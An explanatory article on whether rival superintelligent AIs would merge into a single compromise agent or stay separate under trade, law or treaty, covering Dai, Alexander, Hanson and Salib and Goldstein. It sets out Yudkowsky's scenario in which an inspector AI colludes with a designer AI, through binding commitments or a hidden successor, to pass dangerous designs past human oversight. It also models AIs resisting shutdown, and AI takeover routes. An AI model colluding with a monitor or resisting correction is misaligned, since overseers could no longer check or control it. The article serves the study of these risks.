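# Merging of rival AI agents into a single compromise agent

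## What it means for rival AIs to merge

A merger is a hypothetical way for rival AIs to avoid the losses from fighting one another. Two or more AIs build a new agent, the *compromise agent*, to act for all of them. They give it a goal that mixes their own in agreed proportions, hand it everything they control, and shut down. People who write about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) have discussed the idea since 2008, mostly on mailing lists, forums and blogs. It is a thought experiment with some mathematical analysis, and they still disagree about whether real AIs would ever merge this way.

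The usual illustration comes from Scott Alexander's April 2018 Slate Star Codex post *The Hour I First Believed*. Humans have made an AI that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have made one that wants to convert it into thumbtacks. The two AIs expand until they meet, and each becomes an obstacle to the other's goal.

The two AIs could fight, but Alexander gives several reasons why neither should want to. The loser disappears. Both sides use resources for weapons that they could have used to make paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner may be so weakened that a third party destroys it, and a superintelligence about to lose might do something desperate, such as triggering a vacuum collapse that destroys the universe. Two superintelligences might also both be able to predict who would win, which would leave them little reason to fight.

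Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning and the thumbtack AI 40%. Alexander suggests that each overwrite its own programming with that of a "child superintelligence" whose design they agreed on beforehand. The child would try to turn the universe into a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Alexander calls this kind of merger, in which each side's goals count in proportion to its strength, a *values handshake*.

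### Goals as numbers

An AI's goals can be written as a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The AI's choices can then be described as seeking the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose an AI can have either 50 paperclips for certain or a 60% chance of 100. If its utility is the number of paperclips, it takes the gamble, since 0.6 × 100 = 60. If its utility is the square root of that number, it takes the certain 50, since the square root of 50 is about 7.1 and 0.6 times the square root of 100 is only 6. Both AIs want paperclips, but they differ in how much risk they will take to get more.

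That difference affects whether an AI would agree to the handshake. In a comment on Alexander's earlier Slate Star Codex story, *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a reader called aphyer pointed out that an AI that simply counts paperclips would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half of it. Such an AI is not averse to risk, so the risk of losing a war does not by itself give it a reason to settle.

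An AI can still have a reason to bargain because war is wasteful. If, for illustration, a war would destroy a tenth of all usable matter, then by fighting, the paperclip AI can expect 60% of the remaining nine-tenths, which is 54% of the original stock, and the thumbtack AI can expect 36%. These figures are the *disagreement point*, or what each party would get if bargaining failed. Both would do better under a 60–40 division, or any other that gives the paperclip AI more than 54% but less than 64%, and Alexander does not argue for 60 in particular. He writes loosely in the essay that the shares should follow strength, "or chance of military victory, or whatever".

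The most common proposal for combining two utility functions is a *weighted sum*: multiply each one by an agreed weight and add the results. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the compromise agent would maximise 0.6 × (paperclips) + 0.4 × (thumbtacks). Imagine it in charge of two planets. The ore on the first would make either 10 tonnes of paperclips or 2 tonnes of thumbtacks, and the ore on the second would make 2 tonnes of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. On the first planet paperclips score 0.6 × 10 = 6 and thumbtacks 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent makes paperclips there. On the second, paperclips score 1.2 and thumbtacks 4, so it makes thumbtacks. It ends up with ten tonnes of each. (That is not a 60–40 mix, because the weights in the sum do not fix the proportions of the finished goods.)

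If the two AIs had split each planet in half instead, each would have ended up with six tonnes of its product. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Six tonnes each is not Pareto-optimal, since both AIs would prefer ten tonnes each. Ten tonnes each is, because any more paperclips would have to be made on the second planet, where each tonne of paperclips would mean five fewer tonnes of thumbtacks. Twelve tonnes of paperclips and no thumbtacks is also Pareto-optimal, so a Pareto-optimal outcome can still be terrible for one party.

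The planets illustrate one of the two advantages that Alexander, in the Slate Star Codex essay, sees in a handshake over a treaty that gives each AI half the universe. If some resources suit paperclips and others suit thumbtacks, the merged agent can put everything to its best use without any trading. In an example this small, a treaty that gives each AI the planet that suits it would do just as well. The merged agent does better when nobody knows which planet suits which product when the treaty is signed, or when the answer changes later.

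### One power or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. In a *multipolar* world, several independent agents hold power, as states do today.

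A merger produces a singleton, with one agency at the top, only when it joins the last serious rivals. If two of five AIs merge, four remain and the world is still multipolar. A singleton can also arise without a merger. Bostrom allows for one that contains "an enormous variety of independent agents", each pursuing its own goals, and for a superintelligence that merely enforces certain background conditions and otherwise stays out of sight. Rival AIs might deliberately build something similar, a *treaty enforcer* that polices an agreement between parties that continue to exist and keep their own goals.

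### What a merger is not

Trade is the arrangement most similar to merging. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) compares the two using a pair of corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they remain two firms and bear the costs of haggling, enforcing contracts and missing deals because one side knows something the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on more agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm do not fully share its owners' interests. Dai suspected that AIs could merge without taking on more agency costs, and the case for expecting mergers starts from that suspicion. Two AIs that trade, like two firms, stay separate, so the paperclip AI may sell ore to the thumbtack AI and still care only about paperclips.

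A treaty that divides resources leaves two agents with different goals and a border between them. The paperclip AI makes only paperclips on its side. A merger removes the border and leaves one agent, which makes both AIs' products wherever each is best made.

Alexander's other argument for the handshake is that a merged AI could present "a completely unified front" to a third party. Allies want the same effect when they pool their strength, but they can quarrel over the spoils or change sides once the danger has passed. The compromise agent has no separate members who could leave.

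Merger and conquest both leave one agent where there had been two. A conqueror keeps its own goal and gives the loser's no weight, while a merged agent pursues a compromise between the two. In practice the difference could be small, because the terms of a values handshake depend on each AI's chance of winning a war. If an AI had a 1% chance, its goal would get 1% of the weight in the merged agent, which might look much like defeat to an outside observer.

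Machine-learning engineers also use "merging" to mean something else, often averaging the weights of two neural networks (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to get a third network. Those weights are unrelated to the weights in a weighted sum, and engineers can average them without any agreement between the networks.

### How the idea developed

Dai sent *trade or merge?* to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, on 16 July 2008. The idea of merging AIs had already appeared in fiction. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American defence computer links up with its Soviet counterpart and announces that the two have fused. Dai was already known for b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital money that the bitcoin white paper later cited. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai had started another SL4 thread, titled "prove your source code", two days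 before the message on merging. The two subjects are related because an AI that could prove what program it runs could also prove that it will keep a bargain.

Dai used "merging" to mean "something like" creating a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of the two AIs' utility functions, then transferring all information and physical assets to it. Dai tentatively concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Dai also proposed a variant for minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. Each member of a group rewrites itself to pursue the same combined utility function, and someone, such as a trusted third party, checks that every member has done so. Dai thought the process might stop at two groups, because the last two would have no third party left to trust. In Alexander's later story, two parents jointly design a child, as in Dai's merger, but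 rewrite themselves to become it, as in the variant.

Tim Freeman, who took part in the same discussions, suggested that an AI could prove what its source code is by letting its counterpart watch the manufacture of its replacement, and then handing over to that replacement. Dai noticed that two AIs could use the same procedure to make a single shared successor. In *joint construction*, the parties build the new agent together so that each can inspect it before handing anything over. Dai made this the main idea of a post of 31 July 2009 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the later discussion took place.

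By then Dai had also raised the first serious objection to the simplest form of the idea, less than two months after proposing it. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) uses the example of a paperclip AI and a staple AI to show that one party may refuse a deal based on a plain weighted sum.

The phrase "values handshake" appeared in a Slate Star Codex story, which Alexander wrote around 2012 and reposted in 2017, before it appeared in the 2018 essay. In the story, a newly awakened AI reasons that an older and stronger one almost certainly exists somewhere, simulates it, and tries to negotiate the terms of its own surrender. The simulated AI describes a version of the handshake in which both AIs adopt the average of their value systems, with no adjustment for strength. It also mentions the alternative of leaving the weaker AI alone in its own star system.

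In the story, the elder explains that both sides gain from averaging because most value systems are not diametrically opposed. The essay leaves out this condition. If one AI wants as many paperclips as possible, the other wants as few as possible, and neither cares about anything else, then any gain for one is a loss for the other, and no mixture of their goals can leave both better off.

Alexander published the essay on 1 April, remarking that on that date one can always claim to be kidding. The handshake is part of a half-serious argument that superintelligences across all possible universes would join into a single being that looks rather like God. The paperclip passage does not depend on the rest.

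Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, which asked what mergers would mean for people. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that humans could retire comfortably among far more capable machines, protected by whatever laws those machines used to keep the peace with one another. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. Dai also worried that *corrigible* AIs, which let humans shut them down or change them, might be unable to merge with AIs that are not corrigible, and so lose ground to AIs that can combine freely. Forum writers were still linking to the post in November 2025.

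Hanson's retirement scenario is one version of a wider hope that power will stay spread out. Several AIs would share the world with humanity, and none would be strong enough to dictate to the rest. Some would be *aligned* (with goals that match those of the humans they are meant to serve) and others perhaps not. If Dai's 2008 conclusion is right, this arrangement could end even if no AI ever wins a war, because the AIs could merge.

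## The view that rival AIs will merge into one

People who expect AIs to merge think each AI would do it to get more of what it wants than it could by trading or fighting, not out of goodwill. Dai made the economic part of this case in 2008, and Alexander later added the losses war would cause. Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, have also described ways AIs could come to act as one without formally merging.

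### One check instead of endless haggling

Cooperation between separate AIs has ongoing costs. Suppose the paperclip AI regularly buys ore from the thumbtack AI. They have to agree on a price for every shipment, and each has a reason to mislead the other about how much the ore is worth to it. The buyer has to test the ore and needs some way to punish a short delivery. Some deals that would help both never happen, because neither will reveal enough for the other to spot them. These are the trading costs in Dai's 2008 message, and they would continue for as long as the AIs traded.

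Two human firms can avoid some of these costs by merging, but their agency costs rise. A department head may hoard staff, hide bad news or chase a bonus, and the owners pay to monitor this behavior for as long as the firm exists.

Dai thought AIs could escape agency costs because a compromise agent that really maximises the agreed utility function has no private interests, so nobody needs to watch it afterwards. The founding AIs only have to check, while building it, that it will pursue that function. Dai expected this to be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI is running.

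In a hypothetical case where trading uses 2 units of the two AIs' resources a year and a single check uses 100, merging would take fifty years to save what the check used. Few human firms would wait that long, but an AI that expects to run for millions of years would, and it could justify a check that used thousands of times more resources.

The reasoning applies to any number of AIs. Five AIs that all trade with one another have ten trading relationships to maintain. If two of them merge, the four remaining agents have six, and the merged agent has the same reason to merge with a third AI that the original two had to merge with each other. Dai extended the argument from a deal between two AIs in this way, and tentatively concluded that a whole society of them might voluntarily become a singleton.

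Dai specified that the compromise agent would combine the founders' *priors* (the probabilities they start from before seeing any evidence) as well as their utility functions. If one AI gave an asteroid an 80% chance of containing iron and the other gave it 40%, an equally weighted merger would start from 60%.

Dai also noted that the argument treats an AI as pursuing a fixed objective, a view of intelligence Dai had criticised before. Some of an AI's aims, such as answering philosophical questions, might not fit this view. Dai suggested that once an AI had achieved those aims, its pursuit of the rest would fit well enough. Humans have not finished answering philosophical questions, and the suggestion helps only if an AI can.

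The view also depends heavily on the idea that cooperation is difficult mainly because the parties want different things. Dai remarked in 2019 that most coordination costs in the real world seem to come from differences in values. A merged agent would still have some difficulty coordinating. If it stretched from the Milky Way to Andromeda, a message from one end to the other would take about 2.5 million years, and each end would often have to act without knowing what the other knew. But neither end would have any reason to lie, and much of what people spend on contracts, audits and lawyers goes to guarding against lies.

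### War, treaty and merger compared

Unlike Dai's two corporations, rival superintelligences might go to war. The costs of war that Alexander lists in the Slate Star Codex essay give them another reason to settle.

Suppose the AIs are competing for 100 units of resources, a war would destroy 20 of them, and the odds are 60–40 as before. The paperclip AI can then expect 48 units from fighting and the thumbtack AI 32. A peaceful split would give them 60 and 40.

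The harms of war that Alexander describes do not matter equally to every AI. For an AI that simply counts paperclips, the risk of losing everything is no extra reason to settle, because the expected share of 48 already includes that risk. The material wasted on weapons does give it a reason to settle, as do the threats from third parties and desperate losers. If a war also carried a 10% chance that the loser would destroy everything, the expected shares would fall to 43.2 and 28.8.

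These losses are reasons for peace, but the AIs could also get peace from a treaty, without merging. A treaty leaves both AIs in existence and armed, however, so it holds only while neither would gain by breaking it. Under the 60–40 treaty, the paperclip AI has 60 units. If its chance of winning a war later rose above 75%, it could expect to get more than 60 of the 80 surviving units by attacking. The thumbtack AI, with 40 units, would gain by attacking if its chance rose above 50%. Each AI therefore has to keep watching the other and maintain its defences, which brings back one of the losses they signed the treaty to avoid.

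Drawing lots instead of fighting has the same problem. Suppose the AIs let a random number decide who gets everything, with a 60% chance for the paperclip AI. If the paperclip AI loses the draw, it can still go to war, with a 60% chance of winning. Its overall chance of getting everything is then 84%, so the thumbtack AI would be foolish to agree. A merger avoids this problem if it goes through as planned, because no second AI remains that could attack or break the agreement.

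Alexander's own argument for preferring a merger to a treaty was about production. Suppose that 50 of the 100 units are an ore that makes 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack per unit, and the other 50 are an ore that makes 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks. War, a treaty and a merger then lead to different amounts of each product:

| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| War that destroys 10 units of each ore (expected output) | 72 | 48 |
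| Treaty that splits each ore 60–40 | 90 | 60 |
| Merged agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 100 | 100 |

After a war, the winner could make 120 of its own product from what was left, so each AI's expected output from war is 120 times its chance of winning. Under the treaty, the paperclip AI gets 30 units of each ore and makes 60 + 30 = 90 paperclips, while the thumbtack AI gets 20 units of each and makes 20 + 40 = 60 thumbtacks. The merged agent compares weighted scores, as it did for the two planets, and turns all of the first ore into paperclips and all of the second into thumbtacks. On the second ore, thumbtacks score only slightly higher than paperclips, 0.8 to 0.6.

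Both AIs do best under the merger, but as with the two planets, a treaty could give them the same result. The paperclip AI would only have to swap its 30 units of the second ore for the thumbtack AI's 20 units of the first. The merger's only advantage is that it saves the effort of arranging such swaps. That effort could be large if the AIs had to keep negotiating new swaps, and Alexander's argument would then be the same as Dai's.

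The result also depends on the weights. The merged agent makes 100 of each product whenever the weight on paperclips is between one third and two thirds. At a weight of 0.7, it would make 150 paperclips and no thumbtacks. A thumbtack AI with a 30% chance of winning could expect 36 thumbtacks from a war, so it would rather fight than accept that merger. Dai's objection to the plain weighted sum concerns cases like this.

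### Why the ability to merge might spread

The first very capable AIs might be unable to merge, either because nobody knows how to write down their goals or because they have no way to prove anything about themselves to a rival. Dai argues that competition would favour AIs that can do these things, so the ability would spread even if early AIs lacked it. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai wrote that the ability to coordinate with other AIs would likely be an "important part" of an AI's competitiveness.

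Small savings can matter a lot over time. If two groups of AIs start with equal resources, and one grows by 5% a year because it can merge and wastes less on haggling, while the other grows by 4%, the first will be ten times as large after about 240 years. In a conflict, the advantage could show up much sooner. If four of ten equally strong AIs merge, the new agent controls 40% of all resources, and each of the six others controls 10%. The six could form an alliance, but they would have to trust one another to stay in it.

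Dai made a more general version of the argument in a reply to Hanson, who doubted that AIs would be so much better than people at coordinating. Biological evolution has tried only a small part of the range of possible minds. AI designers, or competition between AIs, will eventually explore much more of it, and Dai thought some of the minds they find are bound to be far better at coordinating than humans. Designers would look for such minds because coordination is useful. Dai accepted that they might have to give up some coordination ability to get something else they wanted, but saw no particular reason to expect that.

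The goals of some AIs might be so tangled with the rest of their neural networks that no one could separate them. Dai saw no reason why an AI with cleanly separable goals could not be nearly as intelligent, and expected it to outcompete the tangled kind because it could merge. Defenders of the view add that an AI may make its own goals clearer as it improves itself, since clearly stated goals are harder for others to manipulate and less likely to drift. They also note that AIs could negotiate over a jointly built successor without having utility functions. Simple goals would be an advantage in either case, because a paperclip maximiser can state what it wants in a sentence, while an AI that cares about everything humans care about would struggle to explain its goals to a merger partner. If this is right, competition would favour the AIs that humans have most reason to fear.

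One objection from biology is that cooperative animals can be exploited by others that take the benefits and give nothing back, which is one reason natural selection has not made every species cooperative. Dai replied that the ability in question includes some way of making sure cooperation is mutual. Merging is supposed to do this by requiring an AI to hand over its resources before the new agent gives its goals any weight. An AI could still cheat if it could secretly keep some of its resources.

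One LessWrong commenter supported Dai by arguing that hunter-gatherers coordinated better than tigers, that farmers coordinated better than hunter-gatherers, and that the European empires divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves while competing fiercely. These historical comparisons are decent evidence that groups which coordinate better tend to get their way. But they give little support to the idea that rivals will merge, because the empires stayed separate and went to war with each other in 1914.

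The selection argument also depends on who does the selecting. While companies and governments still choose which AIs to build, an AI's ability to coordinate will spread only if it is useful to them. A company would want an AI that could strike good bargains with a competitor's AI, but it would presumably try to train out any tendency to hand over the company's assets to a jointly built successor. The argument is more convincing for a later period, when AIs control their own resources and design their own successors.

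### Acting as one without merging

In 2022 Yudkowsky made a stronger claim than Dai's, arguing that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave like a single agent, even if humans have set them against each other. He was attacking safety plans in which humans use one AI to keep another in check.

In his example, an AI designs nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules. Its human operators do not trust it, so they have a second AI inspect every design before anyone builds it. Secretly, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the inspector wants to fill it with paperclips. The humans are counting on the two not to help each other.

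The designer does not need to know what the inspector wants. It can commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets its designs through. If the inspector can examine the designer closely enough to confirm that the commitment is binding, it does better by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. The two AIs don't need a conversation that humans could overhear, because each can predict what the other will do by reasoning about its code.

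Yudkowsky offered another version for readers who do not like arguments about binding commitments. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its nanotechnology design. The inspector, which is far more capable than any human, sees that this superintelligence would divide the universe between the two AIs, so it approves the design. The humans see only a design that has passed inspection. This is close to a secret merger, but the new superintelligence might only divide the universe and police the border, which would make it a treaty enforcer.

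The AIs in these examples act as one agent towards the humans, which is enough to defeat the inspection, but they do not have to do so in anything else. Each still has its own goal and expects its own half of the universe, and they could later disagree about the border. Dai's compromise agent would have no such border. Yudkowsky's claim therefore requires less than Dai's, and is more worrying in the near term, because the AIs only need to cooperate briefly.

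It still depends on one AI being able to verify another's commitment. Yudkowsky says that AIs of roughly human intelligence could not do this, but does not say how much more intelligent they would have to be. An inspector that was only fairly sure the designer would keep its promise would have to weigh the chance of getting half a universe against the chance of getting nothing. If it only wanted paperclips and had little to lose by approving, even a doubtful promise might be enough to persuade it.

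### One AI taking over the economy

A single AI could also come to run everything by outgrowing its competitors, without combining its goals with theirs. Dai described this route in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

Big firms have some advantages over small ones. They can spread the cost of research or a factory over more sales, and some products, such as telephones, become more useful as more people buy them. Dai also mentions a less familiar advantage, which appears when monopolies in different industries merge. Suppose one company makes a component for $20, and a second company sells it to the public as a finished gadget at no further cost. At $50 the gadget would have 50 buyers, and it would lose one buyer for every extra dollar. If each company sets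 its price to maximize its own profit, the first charges the second $60 and the second charges the public $80. They sell 20 gadgets and make $1,200 between them. A merged company would supply the component to itself at cost and charge the public $60. It would sell 40 gadgets and make $1,600, so the owners would earn more even though customers paid less.

Firms stop growing anyway, which Dai attributes to the difficulty of coordinating people rising faster than the number of people. Ten employees form 45 pairs who may need to keep each other informed or may fall out, and a hundred form 4,950. At some point the extra trouble outweighs the advantages of size.

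Dai then imagined a company in which every worker is an AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants. These workers would not compete for promotion or hide their mistakes, and nobody would have to monitor them for shirking. Dai thought this would remove almost all internal coordination costs that come from differences in values, so the company could grow far beyond the size at which human firms stop growing. Considering only efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not control the entire economy.

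Dai suggested that some governments might notice this and place all of their country's productive resources under one AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader or a small group. Other countries would then have to do the same or fall behind, unless they had some other advantage. Carl Shulman had earlier made a similar argument about computer copies of human brains. He thought governments could try to regulate groups of self-sacrificing copies, but a country that did so might fall behind others economically and militarily. Dai expected this process to go further with AGIs than with brain copies. A company that wanted the best brain copy for each job would end up with copies of many different people, who would not all want the same things, whereas copies of a single AGI could probably specialise and still share its goals.

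This route does not require AIs to have utility functions, to negotiate, or to prove anything to a rival. It could happen with AIs that obey humans perfectly. The losing AIs would gain nothing, because a company that drives a competitor out of business has no need to adopt the competitor's goals. The process might also stop short of a singleton, because governments can keep foreign companies out of their markets, which could leave one dominant AI in each of a few large countries. Those AIs, or the people who control them, would then have to choose between trading, fighting and merging.

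Shared values do not solve every problem of large organisations. Perfectly loyal officials in a planning office can still order the wrong number of shoes, because they do not know what people want to wear. Copies of one AI would also tend to make the same mistakes, so a misjudgement that might have ruined one firm could spread through a whole economy. Dai's argument covers only the problems caused by differences in values, and how far an AI-run company could grow depends on how much of the trouble in large organisations has other causes.

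### The view since 2025

Dai returned to the subject in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (November 2025), a list of about 25 problems that Dai had tried to make clearer to other people. One is the risk that AIs' "high coordination ability" will lead to greater economies of scale and a concentration of resources and power. The entry combines the main worries of the two 2019 posts in one line and adds no new argument. It does not mention mergers, and either of Dai's routes could lead to the concentration it describes.

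Under the LessWrong copy of the list, one commenter imagined a meeting between two rival AIs from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. The commenter assumed that the AIs could easily inspect each other's neural networks and would learn everything about each other's goals and commitments, but did not explain how the inspection would work. If this assumption were true, most of the practical difficulty of merging would disappear.

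In 2026 several authors wrote about worlds with many powerful AIs but made little case for merging the AIs' goals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) named large collectives of AIs as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. That claim is about what many AIs could do together, and the members of an extremely capable collective can still disagree about what to use it for.

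Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) deals more directly with whether one AI or many will be in control. Millidge observes that most writing about AI has assumed a singleton. In Millidge's summary of *AI 2027*, an American company's AI either takes over alone or merges and forms a coalition with its Chinese rival, and the two "split the world between them". Merging here means something looser than in Dai's proposal, since a single merged AI would have no rival left to split the world with.

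Millidge also asks when a leading AI could pull far ahead of its rivals by improving itself. It would have to double its capabilities in much less time than its lead over the next AI. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so an AI with a lead of a few months would finish only one or two rounds before its rivals reached the level it started from. Millidge leans weakly against such a runaway. Without one, a singleton is less likely overall, but mergers become more relevant, because AIs that cannot outpace one another will have to deal with one another somehow.

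The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from such a close race, with two strong competitors only a month behind the leading company, OpenBrain. According to a comment under the LessWrong copy of the scenario, Consensus-1, the superintelligence that ends up in charge, limits an AI called Agent-4 to 25% of the resources in space and another, Deep-2, to 50%. It leaves the rest for people to distribute through means such as trade. On that description, Consensus-1 enforces a treaty, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 both survive with their own goals and shares.

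## The view that rival AIs will stay separate under law, trade or treaty

People with conflicting goals mostly live alongside one another without fighting. Courts settle their disputes, contracts make their promises binding, and treaties serve some of the same purposes between states. Those who expect AIs to stay separate think similar arrangements could give rival AIs most of the benefits of a merger while letting each keep its own goal.

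### One law for humans and AIs

Robin Hanson made an early version of this case in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009). At a workshop he had just attended, about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots (his word for AIs of every kind) must have the right values. Hanson thought they had missed something more important. People forced to emigrate, he argued, would look for a country where their skills were in demand, things they liked were cheap and they were protected from theft and violence, rather than choose one by how its inhabitants answer survey questions about values.

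Hanson applied the comparison to two periods. While AIs are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want AIs that are as capable as possible and obey the law, because those make the best trading partners. Such an AI could have almost any goals, as long as it pursued them through trade. Later, when humans have few useful skills, they will be more like people choosing a country to retire to. Their savings could still buy a comfortable life if the AIs respected property rights, and Hanson thought the prospects for this were good if AIs used the same law with humans as with each other.

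Readers objected that powerful AIs might exterminate everyone. Hanson replied the next day in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He argued that a majority could always agree to rob and kill some small group, such as retirees, but organising this would take a lot of effort, and the first success would make the next one easier, so each member of the majority would worry about being in the next group. If the intended victims were well integrated into society, they would also hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest another target. Hanson therefore wanted AIs to live and trade among humans as they gained power, instead of developing apart from them.

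*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a LessWrong post on Hanson's argument, starts from the idea that a powerful AI would seem to gain by taking a human's property if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of what the human would produce with it. Suppose some land is worth 100 to an AI, seizing it costs 30, and the owner would use it to produce goods worth 10. The AI gains 70 by theft and takes the land. If the theft also made other AIs so nervous that the thief had to spend another 80 on protecting itself from them, it would lose 10 and leave the owner alone. The law protects the owner even though no AI in this example cares about humans, because the AIs need the law to protect them from each other.

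Law among AIs would protect humans only if the AIs think that an attack on humans makes an attack on one of them more likely. Workers have a personal reason to protect retirees, since they expect to grow old, but no AI will turn into a human. AIs could agree on a rule that protects every AI and no human, much as the European empires divided Africa by agreement among themselves. But even the strongest AI might expect newer models to overtake it, so it would have some reason to support a rule against the strong robbing the weak. That rule would also protect humans if excluding them were more trouble than it was worth.

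The law would also have to last. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson discussed the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of proving that an AI, and every AI it went on to build, would always have benign values. Hanson thought it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. Pensions work a little like this, except that humans in Hanson's future would depend on courts run by AIs rather than by younger people.

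The 2019 argument was that AIs able to merge would not need law. Dai concluded from it that working to preserve today's legal institutions for the AI era would probably be futile.

Hanson called the claim of vastly better coordination among AIs "implausible on its face", though he was open to arguments for it. He had earlier remarked that even agents with perfectly matching values can coordinate badly. A merged agent spread across two galaxies could have this problem, but its parts would still have no reason to fight, so the remark is weak evidence that AIs would need law.

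Hanson's scepticism is stronger as a doubt about whether AIs could merge at all. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. A scan shows brain activity, but not whether the person will keep a promise.

### Gradual or sudden change

Another argument for continued separation is historical. One commenter on Dai's post preferred to start any forecast by assuming that AI would not change long-term trends, and then look for evidence that it would. Most technologies have not disrupted recent centuries' trends in how people resolve conflicts. The commenter thought cooperation had been growing worldwide for several centuries and expected smarter AIs to continue that growth without a sudden break.

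If so, AIs would gradually get better at coordinating, and some would be better at it than others. Humans might hand over control of most important things while AIs were only modestly better at coordinating than people and could not yet act perfectly as one. Humans could also watch power become more concentrated and try to stop it before it went too far.

The political history of the last eighty years gives this view some support. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because colonies became independent. International trade grew enormously over the same period. Countries can evidently cooperate more without merging. Over several thousand years, however, conquest and union replaced many small tribes and kingdoms with far fewer large states, so the forecast depends on which period one chooses.

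It is also hard to forecast mergers from a trend in cooperation. Trade between AIs can grow gradually, but a merger requires an AI to hand over everything it has and shut down all at once. Inspection methods could improve slowly for a long time before one is good enough for a merger, and several mergers might then follow quickly. The early warning would come from improvements in these methods, since no AIs would have merged yet.

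### Contracts instead of conquest

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose bringing AIs under ordinary law by letting them make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Their main concern is conflict between humans and AIs with different goals. They add that if two rival groups of humans each aligned an AI to their own narrow interests, those AIs would also be in conflict, and the same reasoning can be applied to two AIs.

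Under present law an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has a reason to shut it down or reprogram it, and the AI has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game in which each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
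| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI does not attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for them either way, and the AI faces the same choice. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

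A contract not to fight would not solve the problem, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs only a right not to be deleted, so that humans could still make them work but would have to treat them less badly. With the numbers above, this right can keep the peace, because humans can give up 1,500 of their 5,000 and make obedience worth more to the AI than rebellion. The right could not keep the peace if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 to humans. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

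Salib and Goldstein propose making ordinary trade worth more than an attack. An AI might, for example, develop a vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce a deal that small, and both sides gain from it. In their model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

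Trade makes peace stable in this model, but war is also stable, because an AI that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Each side therefore needs some confidence that the other will choose peace. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law can also help with this, by giving everyone an obvious set of rules to expect others to follow.

The model also ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed before peace became the better choice. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and an attack would still be worth more. AIs might make thousands of exchanges a day, which would make the discount on each one tiny. But a 0.1%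 chance before each exchange that the other side would attack and win would reduce the value of the series as much as a 0.1% discount. More frequent exchanges would help only if they lowered the chance per exchange.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914, and Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as a possible case of a country attacking before a rival grew too strong. Two AIs might overtake each other in months, so they would have reason to fear a rival's growth more often than states do.

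Applying the model to rival AIs also requires a court they cannot ignore. Salib and Goldstein limit the model to AIs of moderate power, roughly comparable to humans, and accept that much stronger ones might need nothing from people. Two superintelligences might still benefit from trading with each other, but a human court could not enforce their contracts.

### What merging adds to trade

If rival AIs can trade reliably, merging offers them less than it first appears to. As the example of the two ores showed, it saves only the resources they would use to arrange swaps, check that both sides keep their word, and maintain defences in case one does not.

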